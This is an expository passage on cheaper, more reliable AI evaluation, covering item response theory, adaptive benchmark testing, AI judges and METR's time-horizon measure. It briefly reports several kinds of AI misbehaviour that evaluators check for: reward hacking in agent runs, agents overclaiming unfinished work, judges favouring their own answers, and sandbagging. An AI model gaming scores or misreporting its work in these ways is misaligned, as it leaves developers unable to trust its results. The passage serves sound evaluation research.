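With a discrimination of 1, an item that a model solves half the time provides 0.25 units of information. An item it solves 95 percent of the time provides only 0.0475, about a fifth as much. The ability estimate has a standard error of 0.2 with 100 items of the first kind, and matching that takes 526 of the second kind. High discrimination can make up for an unsuitable difficulty, because doubling the discrimination quadruples the information at the same probability of success.

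The information from different items can be added up only if their results are independent given the model's ability. The LessWrong post *Enough is enough* points out that real benchmark data violate this condition, so it reduces the total by a correction factor.

### Tests that adapt to the model

An item that suits a weak model may be almost useless for a strong one, so no fixed selection is best for both. Computerized adaptive tests, which educators have long used to test people, choose each item based on the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted the two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models. During a test, their program updates its estimate of the new model's ability after every answer, then picks the unused item that is most informative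 at that ability.

Suppose every item has an a of 1, and abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test starts with an item of difficulty 0. If the model solves it, the ability estimate rises to 0.40, and the next item has a difficulty close to 0.4. If the model gets that item wrong, the estimate falls to 0.07. The program can stop after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough. Under the standard-error rule, one model needed about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

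With items chosen this way, strong and weak models may both get about half of them right, so the test result is the ability estimate rather than the percentage of right answers.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six older open models, using 61 to 94 of the intermediate versions that each model's developers had published. They used results on one benchmark to predict the versions' ranks on another with a similar purpose. They also measured how much the results jumped from one version to the next, since a useful test should show steady progress during training. Lower numbers are better in both halves of the table.

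| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Jumps, 10 items | Jumps, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, share of right answers | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, ability estimate | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, almost all the improvement in rank prediction comes from estimating ability instead of counting right answers. The smoother results come from choosing items adaptively. With these results, Hofmann and colleagues also replied to Madaan and colleagues, who had written of a "false promise of item response theory" because short fixed tests fluctuated more than random ones. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed the problem in the 100-item tests from tinyBenchmarks, which had a jump score of 30.5, against 19.8 for 100 random items. Adaptive tests lowered the score to 6.1.

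Errors in estimated item difficulty can distort a comparison of two models more in an adaptive test than in a fixed one, because the models may share few items. When both models answer the same items, such an error affects both and largely cancels out.

### Estimating the difficulty of new items

Before an item can go into an adaptive test, someone has to run many models on it, which becomes expensive if the benchmark's owners keep replacing items to avoid contamination. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues instead predict an item's difficulty from its text. They first estimated difficulties in the usual way, using the answers of 184 language models on 25 datasets. An older language model, Llama-3-8B, then turned each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small neural network learned to predict the difficulty from that list. The predictions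 correlated strongly with the usual estimates, and one network for all the datasets did about as well as a separate one for each.

Adaptive testing reduced the number of items needed by up to 82 percent in one experiment. This is a best case, because the 200 test takers were simulations whose answers followed the statistical model exactly. The savings also depended on having many items to choose from. On the safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024, 50 adaptively chosen items were enough for 95 percent reliability when they came from a large collection, but not when they came from a small one.

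To produce more questions, Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write them at a requested difficulty. They rewarded the model when the network's predicted difficulty was close to the requested one. The reward doesn't depend on whether the question is sound, and one of their published examples is flawed. In a question about how the rate of a chemical reaction depends on temperature, options B and C are the same formula, which is also the correct answer.

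Predicting difficulty is harder for agent tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports that predictions are less accurate on benchmarks the predictor hasn't seen, and that changing the method of estimating difficulty doesn't eliminate the drop. Predictions made without running agents are therefore most useful for adding items to a benchmark that already has many calibrated ones.

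### Shorter safety tests

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks with between 100 and 11,435 items. They counted safe answers as correct, so θ becomes a kind of safety ability. Each benchmark had results from 29 to 82 models. They repeatedly set ten models aside at random, calibrated the items on the others, and checked whether a short test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. Their target was a rank correlation above 0.90, where 1 means the same order.

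The adaptive test saved at least 80 percent of the items on every benchmark where it could reach that target. The largest saving, 99.9 percent, was on AIR-Bench 2024, where about six of the 5,694 items were enough. Fixed selections, which use the same items for every model, saved between 80 and 99.8 percent. One way to build one is to keep adding the item that most reduces the models' combined standard error. This avoids choosing many items that all suit the same models of middling ability.

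*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports similar savings with 192 models and eight benchmarks, where 1 to 3 percent of the questions were enough to predict performance.

Six items can rank ten models only if the models differ widely, and the ranking doesn't show how safe any of them is. By the calculation for rare failures, a model that gives six safe answers out of six could still fail on 39 percent of similar items. A developer can use such a test to see whether a new version is safer than the last, but deciding whether to release it requires an estimate of how often it fails.

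Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that ability estimates separate models whose ordinary scores are all close to 100 percent. On a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95 percent, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Part of this spread comes from the scale used. Scores of 95.7 and 99.9 percent look similar, but the first means 43 unsafe answers and the second means one, so counting failures also shows the difference. The estimates for the safest models are also uncertain, because they depend on a handful of failures.

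### Several abilities at once

The methods so far mostly estimate one ability per model for each benchmark. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict performance on many benchmarks from one short test. They ran 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks, such as school mathematics, programming and questions about business. Their statistical model assigns each AI model a general ability, which affects every item, and three other abilities, which matter more for some items than for others. Two models with the same general ability can therefore have different chances of answering a programming item correctly.

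In each of 20 rounds, the researchers calibrated the items on 55 models and tested the other ten. At each step, the adaptive test used the item expected to reduce the uncertainty of the predictions most. The average prediction error on 112 tasks the models had not attempted was less than 7 percentage points after 16 items and less than 6 after 128. Some error was unavoidable because the researchers checked each prediction against results on just 128 items.

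Although the 112 tasks were new to the ten tested models, the 55 calibration models had already answered all of them, so the result doesn't show that 16 items can predict performance on a benchmark nobody has run. An average error of almost 7 points is small enough for a first look at a new model's strengths, but too large for choosing between two similar models for a particular task. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

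Krumdick and colleagues also counted tokens, because some items use far more than others. An item about finding errors in tables used 60 times as many as one about world religions. Choosing items by their information divided by their expected number of tokens reduced the tokens needed to get the error below 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing only the items expected to use the fewest tokens didn't work.

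Hofmann and colleagues also got worse results with several abilities than with one. The two findings are compatible, because a single benchmark with similar items may need only one ability, and extra ones give the method more to estimate from the same data. Krumdick and colleagues found much smaller differences between one and several abilities when they predicted results on tasks the model had already partly answered. Agents' abilities also seem to vary by benchmark. In *Messier* (2026), which collects results from many agent benchmarks, the rankings have a common component but differ substantially between benchmarks.

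### Agents: ranks survive a new harness, scores do not

Shorter tests would save the most money with agents, but an agent benchmark often has only 50 to 300 tasks, and results depend on the harness. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of past attempts solved. By the information formula, a task with a pass rate of 30 or 70 percent is still 84 percent as informative as one with a pass rate of 50 percent.

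Ndzomga tested the rule on past results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven of the benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. SciCode had only four tasks in the 30–70 percent range, too few for the rule to work. On the other seven benchmarks, the rule removed between 44 and 70 percent of the tasks. For the six of these with cost data, the typical cost of testing one agent would fall from about $720 to $280, if costs are proportional to the number of tasks.

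Ndzomga simulated a new harness by choosing the tasks using agents from all the other harnesses, then testing the choice on the one left out. The average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.93. The predicted scores were much less accurate than the rankings, as measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. Averaged over several ways of choosing tasks, R² fell from 0.74 when one agent was left out to 0.50 when a whole harness was left out, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.91 to 0.87. On Online Mind2Web, R² was below zero for a new harness even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

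For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Under the old harness, every agent solves the same 30 tasks, no agent solves a different 30, and agents differ only on the other 40. An agent's full score is therefore 30 points plus 0.4 times its percentage on those 40. Three agents that solve 40, 50 and 60 percent of them have full scores of 46, 50 and 54. Now suppose a new harness has a better browser that lets every agent solve 20 of the previously impossible tasks. The real scores become 66, 70 and 74, but the old formula still predicts 46, 50 and 54. Every prediction is 20 points too low, but the order is still right.

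The order stays the same because the new harness helps all three agents equally. If only the weakest agent could use the new browser, it would score 66 and come first, and the 40 selected tasks would not show the change. This could happen in practice, since Claude and OpenAI models did better in different harnesses on Online Mind2Web. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has only two harnesses per benchmark, so most of the evidence about new harnesses comes from Terminal-Bench, which has 23 and where the rank correlation was 0.98.

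Some of the agreement between the rankings arises because the selected tasks are part of the full benchmark. Dropping a task that every agent fails also can't change the order, because that task adds nothing to any score. Random selections of the same size often did nearly as well on average, but a single random selection could be poor. On Online Mind2Web, the rank correlations for random selections ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

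Ndzomga defends the focus on ranks by arguing that faulty tasks and the influence of the harness make absolute scores misleading. Ranks are unaffected if such a problem shifts every agent's score by the same amount. But contamination raises the scores of the models that have seen the answers, which can also change the ranking.

The rule also discards the tasks that past agents almost never solved. If a new agent is the first to solve them, its score on the shorter test won't reflect that, even though this may be the most important thing to know about the agent. Ndzomga recommends full runs after a large jump in capability, and advises against using the rule for claims about absolute capability.

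### Models stronger than those used for calibration

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. Each method could use a new model's results on 50 items. In one experiment, the researchers divided the models at random, so the new models resembled those used for calibration. In the other, they calibrated on the weaker half and tested on the top 30 percent. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

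| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items, corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For models similar to those it had learned from, a regression on random items was more accurate than tinyBenchmarks, so careful item selection matters less than learning from other models' results. For stronger models, the regression failed badly because what it had learned from weaker models didn't apply to them. tinyBenchmarks also lost its advantage on these stronger models and was only about as accurate as a plain average.

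The method in the last row stays useful for longer. It takes the plain average on the sample and corrects it if the sample seems unusually easy or hard:

estimate = average on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average on the rest − predicted average on the sample)

Here n is the number of tested items and N is the size of the benchmark. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of the sample right, and predictions based on other models' answers give it an average of 58 percent on the sample and 63 percent on the rest. The sample seems to be about 5 points harder than the rest, so on a large benchmark the corrected estimate is about 65 percent. If the predictions are useless, the correction is zero on average and does little harm. With 200 items, however, the corrected average was only about 2 percent more accurate than the plain average for stronger models.

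Zhang and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even among similar models. Random sampling with 100 items had an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the best method with 50 items.

Maia Polo and colleagues anticipated the main problem. They tested their method on the most recent quarter of the models, where it still worked well, and advised regularly updating the items and their estimated difficulties. Their test was easier to pass than one calibrated on the weaker half of the models, because a newer model is not necessarily stronger than all the older ones. Hofmann and colleagues describe a limit that also applies to adaptive tests. All the items that no calibration model solved get the same maximum difficulty, and a much stronger new model soon reaches them. The test then has no good way to select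 among them until evaluators recalibrate it.

Shorter tests are therefore safer for tracking versions of a familiar model than for measuring a new frontier model. When Ndzomga added agents in the order they had appeared on the leaderboards, the average rank correlation was 0.95. Zhang and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they tested predicted scores, not ranks. For the score of a frontier model, a random sample with the correction seems the best choice, though it requires a larger sample.

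### Few models and many items

Exam boards can calibrate an item on thousands of students, but AI evaluators often have a few dozen models and thousands of items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation under 18,000 conditions, with item difficulties and model abilities taken from six real benchmarks. Simulating the data let them compare the estimates with the true values. Classical methods of fitting the statistical model could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models, or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) also found, in simulations, that the popular fitting program py-irt was substantially less accurate than the alternatives.

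The safety study by Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models for SafetyBench and set ten aside, which left only 19 for estimating the difficulty and discrimination of up to 11,435 items. Even if all the abilities were known and every item had a pass rate of 50 percent and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of each difficulty estimate would be 0.46 units, compared with 0.09 for 500 models. Choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination makes the problem worse, because some of those estimates are high only by chance.

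The best reply is to test the rankings directly on models that had no part in the calibration, as Spagliardi and colleagues did. Errors in individual item estimates can cancel out over a test, so the ranking may be right even if many of the estimates are poor. That supports using the short test to rank models, but not interpreting a particular item's estimated difficulty.

More data also makes difficulty estimates more stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 models into two random groups and estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU items separately in each. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. But the 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size, and a random split puts closely related models in both groups. The estimates are stable for those families, but different items could be hard for other kinds of models.

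Most evaluators can't collect so many results themselves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) and Ndzomga both call on benchmark operators to publish results for every item, not just totals. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) offers a way to use incomplete records, in which different models answered different items.

### Faulty items that look informative

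An item with a wrong answer key often has low discrimination, because strong models are marked wrong on it as often as weak ones. Adaptive tests tend to avoid such items. Hofmann and colleagues checked this with a list of known labelling errors in MMLU. A random selection of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive selection.

Other faults can raise an item's discrimination. The SWE-bench item that requires a parameter named `edit_only` is nearly impossible for a model that hasn't seen the fix. If the stronger models have also seen more of the project's later code, they pass and the weaker ones fail. The item then has high discrimination, so an adaptive test would favour it, although it measures memory. An item in a safety benchmark can also separate models well because it tests their reasoning rather than their safety.

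Ndzomga's rule doesn't protect against this either. It keeps 28 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50, so at least two of the selected tasks must be faulty. Each faulty task also affects the result more in a short test.

The statistics can't reveal these faults, so someone has to read the items. This is more practical with a short fixed test, since checking 100 items takes experts far less time than checking 14,000.

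## AI judges: how much human grading they can replace

Even a shorter test has to be marked, and a simple program can't grade an essay or a piece of medical advice. Human experts are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use an AI judge instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described the usual formats, in which the judge either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer.

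Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades saves at most about half of the human labels, however many answers it marks (*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ICLR 2025).

### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

A judge can pass bad answers or reject good ones. Suppose it passes a share q₁ of the good answers and rejects a share q₀ of the bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a model with true accuracy θ then gets an average score of

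judged score = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, a model with a true accuracy of 60 percent scores 66 percent, and one with a true accuracy of 90 percent scores 84 percent. The judge overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, but still ranks them correctly because its error rates are the same for both.

When a judge's error rates differ between models, it can rank the models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues prove this for a judge that is worse than the models it grades. For example, a judge might answer 100 true-or-false questions itself, get 80 right, and pass every answer that matches its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 and 10 more, so B is better, by 90 to 85. But the judge rejects the extra right answers and passes the wrong answers it shares with each model, so it gives A a score of 95 and B a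 score of 90.

Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly. Still, Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models from 2024 using the answers of Llama-3 70B, which gets 79 percent of MMLU right, and the ranking changed considerably.

A high rate of agreement with humans doesn't rule this out. A judge that agrees with them on 85 percent of answers can score one model up to 15 points too high and another up to 15 points too low. Without further assumptions, only a gap of more than 30 points between two models' scores guarantees that the judge ranks them in the same order as humans would. But a simulated judge that was right only 60 percent of the time ranked the models almost perfectly, because its errors were random.

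### Correcting the scores with human labels

Evaluators can measure a judge's bias by having people grade a small random sample of the same model's answers. The correction, called prediction-powered inference, is

corrected score = judge's average on many answers + average of (human − judge) on a few

Suppose the judge passes 78 percent of 10,000 answers. People grade another 200 and pass 146 of them, while the judge passes 160. The judge's pass rate is 7 points too high on this sample, so the corrected score is 71 percent. Scores corrected this way are right on average even if the judge is badly biased.

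However, the measured gap has a sampling error of its own, and with a poor judge the result can be less precise than the human grades alone. A weight λ solves this problem:

corrected score = human average + λ × (judge's average on many − judge's average on the few)

With λ = 1 this is the first formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If the judge has marked so many answers that its average on them is practically exact, the variance with n human labels is

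[Var(H) − 2λ Cov(H, J) + λ² Var(J)] / n

where H is the human score of an answer and J is the judge's score. The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(H, J) / Var(J), and it is then

(1 − ρ²) Var(H) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and judge scores. The number of human labels needed for a given precision is also multiplied by 1 − ρ². A ρ of about 0.71 halves that number, while a ρ of 0.5 reduces it by only a quarter.

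Suppose the judge in the example passes 138 of the 146 good answers and 22 of the 54 bad ones. It agrees with the human graders 85 percent of the time, but the correlation between its grades and theirs, ρ, is only 0.60. The best weight for the judge's grades is 0.66, which gives a corrected score of 71.7 percent. The standard error falls from 3.1 points to 2.5, so the estimate is as precise as one from about 310 human labels alone, though it uses only 200.

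### The limit and why it holds

The theorem applies when answers are scored right or wrong and humans label a random sample of them. It covers every correction method that is right on average regardless of the judge's errors. Dorner and colleagues show that no such method can beat the weighted formula. They then assume that the judge agrees with humans on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge saves at most half of the labels.

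On true-or-false questions, the judge's rate of agreement equals its own accuracy, so the condition means the judge is no more accurate than the model. On other tasks, the comparison makes sense only if grading an answer is about as hard as producing one.

The limit exists because a strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge that is no more accurate makes at least as many grading errors. If a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and a judge agrees with humans on 95, the judge at best catches all five wrong answers and also rejects five good ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Here ρ² is 0.47, and it approaches 0.5 as both rates approach 100 percent. A judge that passed everything would also agree with humans on 95 answers, but it would save no labels.

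The proof fixes the model's accuracy and the rate of agreement, and varies the share of wrong answers the judge catches. The correlation is strongest when the judge catches all of them or none. If it catches all, ρ² stays below one half. If it catches none, as the judge of the true-or-false questions did, ρ² is at most one ninth.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, AI judges could usually save well under half of the human grading. The saving stayed below half even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it graded. It reached half or more only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities instead of verdicts did a little better.

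### When a judge can save more

A more accurate judge raises the limit. If it makes half as many errors as the model, it can save up to three quarters of the labels, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 95 percent. A judge can be this much more accurate than the model when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A judge with a reference answer only has to compare two texts, and a judge that can run a program can test whether it works. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that use explicit checks to reach their verdicts.

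Easier checks may also help where people can't grade the answers themselves. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a proposal to accept answers to very hard mathematics problems unless someone can point to a specific mistake that others can check.

Lee and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the task. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, none of seven judges gave a more precise result than the same number of human labels alone. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini did. Their correction solves the equation for the judged score for θ:

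θ = (judged score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If q₀ and q₁ are equal, this beats human grading alone only when both are above about 0.85. The weighted formula, with the best weight, is never less precise than the human labels. Lee and colleagues' formula has the advantage that it still works when the share of right answers differs between the labelled sample and the test, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both.

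### Why old labels don't transfer to a new version

Developers would like to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for each new version of an agent. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether this works with 35 agents on 250 items from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged each code change without seeing the test results. For the typical agent, the judges passed between 40 and 66 percent of the changes that failed the tests. They were also more likely to pass a failed change from a stronger agent, even on the same item, with a difference of 21 to 26 points between the stronger and weaker halves of the agents.

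Reusing the judge's error rates from the old version raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The increase is this large because the formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is only about 0.21 for GPT-5 mini and a typical agent. A 4-point shift in the judge's errors therefore becomes a 19-point error in the result.

Uncorrected verdicts can also mislead developers. After one change to the harness and settings of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of items it solved fell by 0.4 points, which is well within chance, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed a gain of 9.6 points.

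Some of these judging errors may instead be errors in the tests. SWE-bench Verified rejects some correct fixes, and a rejected fix is more likely to be correct if it came from a strong agent. In Li's study, people had not yet independently reviewed the code changes.

Collecting fresh labels for both versions removes the bias, but the judge then saves little labelling. With 80 labelled tasks, it narrowed the confidence interval for the difference between them by only 5 percent, equivalent to saving about 10 percent of the labels. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge helps only if it is accurate on the few where they differ.

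### Bias and repeatability in recent judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges. Each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, so a fair judge would favour each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost exactly fair, but Qwen 3 8B favoured one position 69 percent of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most biased judges even though their verdicts hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test. Longer answers had almost no advantage with any judge, although the study used only one set of grading instructions.

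They also warn that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9 percent of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.51. The correction for chance can't explain the whole gap, because 84.9 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa probably includes them.

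Judges may also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and even the models with the weakest answers favoured themselves. Li found mixed evidence of this preference in verdicts on web agents. Choosing a different judge may not remove this bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models similar to themselves. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that a large panel of judges can be worth only a few independent votes if they make the same mistakes.

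How consistently an AI judge repeats its own verdicts varies with the task. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. Its verdict changed at least once on 10 of the prompts, but the same model won overall every time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished, reviewing each of 774 cases eight times. It gave the same verdict all eight times in 91 percent of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 verdicts on average to have a 95 percent chance of matching the result of 50 verdicts.

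### Reporting a judged score

Lee and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected score with a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both the test answers and the human labels. Li's results suggest that developers should collect those labels on current outputs from every system they compare, using the same tasks for each. Evaluators should also show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording the request made verdicts less consistent on all four of its tasks, and recommends comparing that effect with how much the judge's verdicts vary when the same request is repeated.

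*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a judge's bias hides an improvement. A student tests an instruction that makes a model write more plainly, and the judge finds no difference on 60 items. But the judge is biased toward long answers, and the instruction makes answers shorter. Correcting the result with human labels shows that the instruction helps.

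### Models that write tests and question other models

Models can also write the tests. AI Evaluation Digest describes AI Gamestore, a set of 100 video games that AI models generated and people then validated, which saves people from designing and programming each game. Games can also compute scores automatically, which avoids the need for a judge.

If a model writes both the questions and the answer key, the key has the same limits as a judge. Dorner and colleagues used the judge's own answers as the key in their MMLU experiments. A key that is wrong as often as the tested model can therefore save at most about half of the human labels. A test writer can sometimes avoid this limit by starting from the answer, for example by choosing the solutions of an equation and then constructing the equation.

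Checking each item doesn't show whether the test as a whole leaves something out. To find gaps, designers can list the abilities each item requires and look for abilities that few items cover. AI Gamestore lists these abilities for every game. If a test should represent ordinary use, designers can also compare the generated items with a sample of real requests.

In automated probing, one model questions another and adapts its questions to the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 this way to search for memorised SWE-bench fixes. People don't have to write every follow-up question, and an AI judge can select the conversations they should read, much as agents did the preliminary work in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro.

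A person can read the conversation to confirm a fault that the probing model reports. Knowing how many faults the probing missed is harder. As with sandbagging, evaluators can plant known faults in some models and count how many the probing finds. If it finds all 20 of 20 planted faults, they can be 95 percent confident that it finds at least 86 percent of faults of that kind.

Evaluators can also estimate the total number of faults by comparing two separate searches. Suppose the first finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second search found 12 of the first search's 40 faults, or 30 percent. If it also found about 30 percent of all faults, there are about 100 in total, and the two searches together found 58 of them. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same faults. Two AI models may well do so, which is a good reason to have people do one of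 the searches.

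## METR's time horizon: measuring models that solve most of the test

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI agents in units of human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs an agent on the same tasks. It then estimates the agent's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing it. In January 2026, METR (2026) put this horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and three and a half hours for GPT-5.

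This scale is useful partly because it has no fixed maximum. An ordinary benchmark saturates when models solve nearly all of its items, and it can then no longer distinguish between strong models. On the knowledge test MMLU, frontier models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024, and about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. A time horizon, measured in hours of human work, can keep rising, but only if the test includes long enough tasks.

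### From human times to a curve

The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. A longer task, speeding up a trading simulation by writing code for graphics chips, takes about eight hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays people to attempt a task, keeps the times of those who succeed, and takes the geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The agent then makes six independent runs at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

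p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty. The fit chooses h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent, so h is the time horizon. β is the steepness of the curve, and it determines the horizon at other success rates. The 80 percent horizon is

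h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.6. With that value, the curve predicts a success rate of 98 percent on one-minute tasks, 82 percent on one-hour tasks, 66 percent on four-hour tasks and 37 percent on 30-hour tasks.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies across two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. In METR's results for tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand people could solve a thousand one-hour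 mathematics problems at the same time, so those problems don't make a thousand-hour task.

METR starts an evaluation on a small development set, where it chooses a harness and fixes faults that make the model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The main test takes about 1,000 runs. In theory they could finish in a day, but the computing setup breaks and some tasks need repair. METR checks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the intended work. AI models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks that the token budget was large enough. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

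### What happens when the hard tasks run out

METR's January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval, relative to the estimate, from 4.4 times to 2.3 times. But in its February progress report, METR (2026) already called the larger suite "nearly saturated".

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

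The interval is so wide because the curve is nearly flat where it crosses 50 percent. With a β of 0.6, raising the agent's success rate at 12 hours from 50 to 60 percent moves the crossing to about 24 hours, and lowering it to 40 percent moves the crossing to about 6. Sampling error can easily be that large, since an agent that passes half of 31 tasks, with the same result on every run, has a standard error of 9 points on its success rate. A weaker agent has many failures on long tasks, which constrain the lower end of its curve. Opus 4.6 had few such failures, and no task in the suite takes more than about 30 hours, so where its curve crosses 50 percent depends largely on the curve's shape at shorter task lengths.

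This can lower a model's horizon when its results improve. In a research note, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Strong models occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and a steep curve gives such failures a probability near zero. The curve fitted to the original results predicts about one failure in 50 runs at a one-minute task, while the steeper curve fitted to the altered results predicts roughly one in 400. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which moves the 50 percent crossing towards longer tasks.

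METR had made a mistake with a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, its program penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

Other defensible choices change the estimate even more. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Most of the difference comes from a handful of AI research tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public ones. The lower estimate is still inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the interval accurately reflected how uncertain the estimate was. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

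### Longer tasks, and tasks without a timed human

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but that requires timing people on them. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The typical four attempts would cost $32,000. Few experienced programmers could take a month off to make an attempt.

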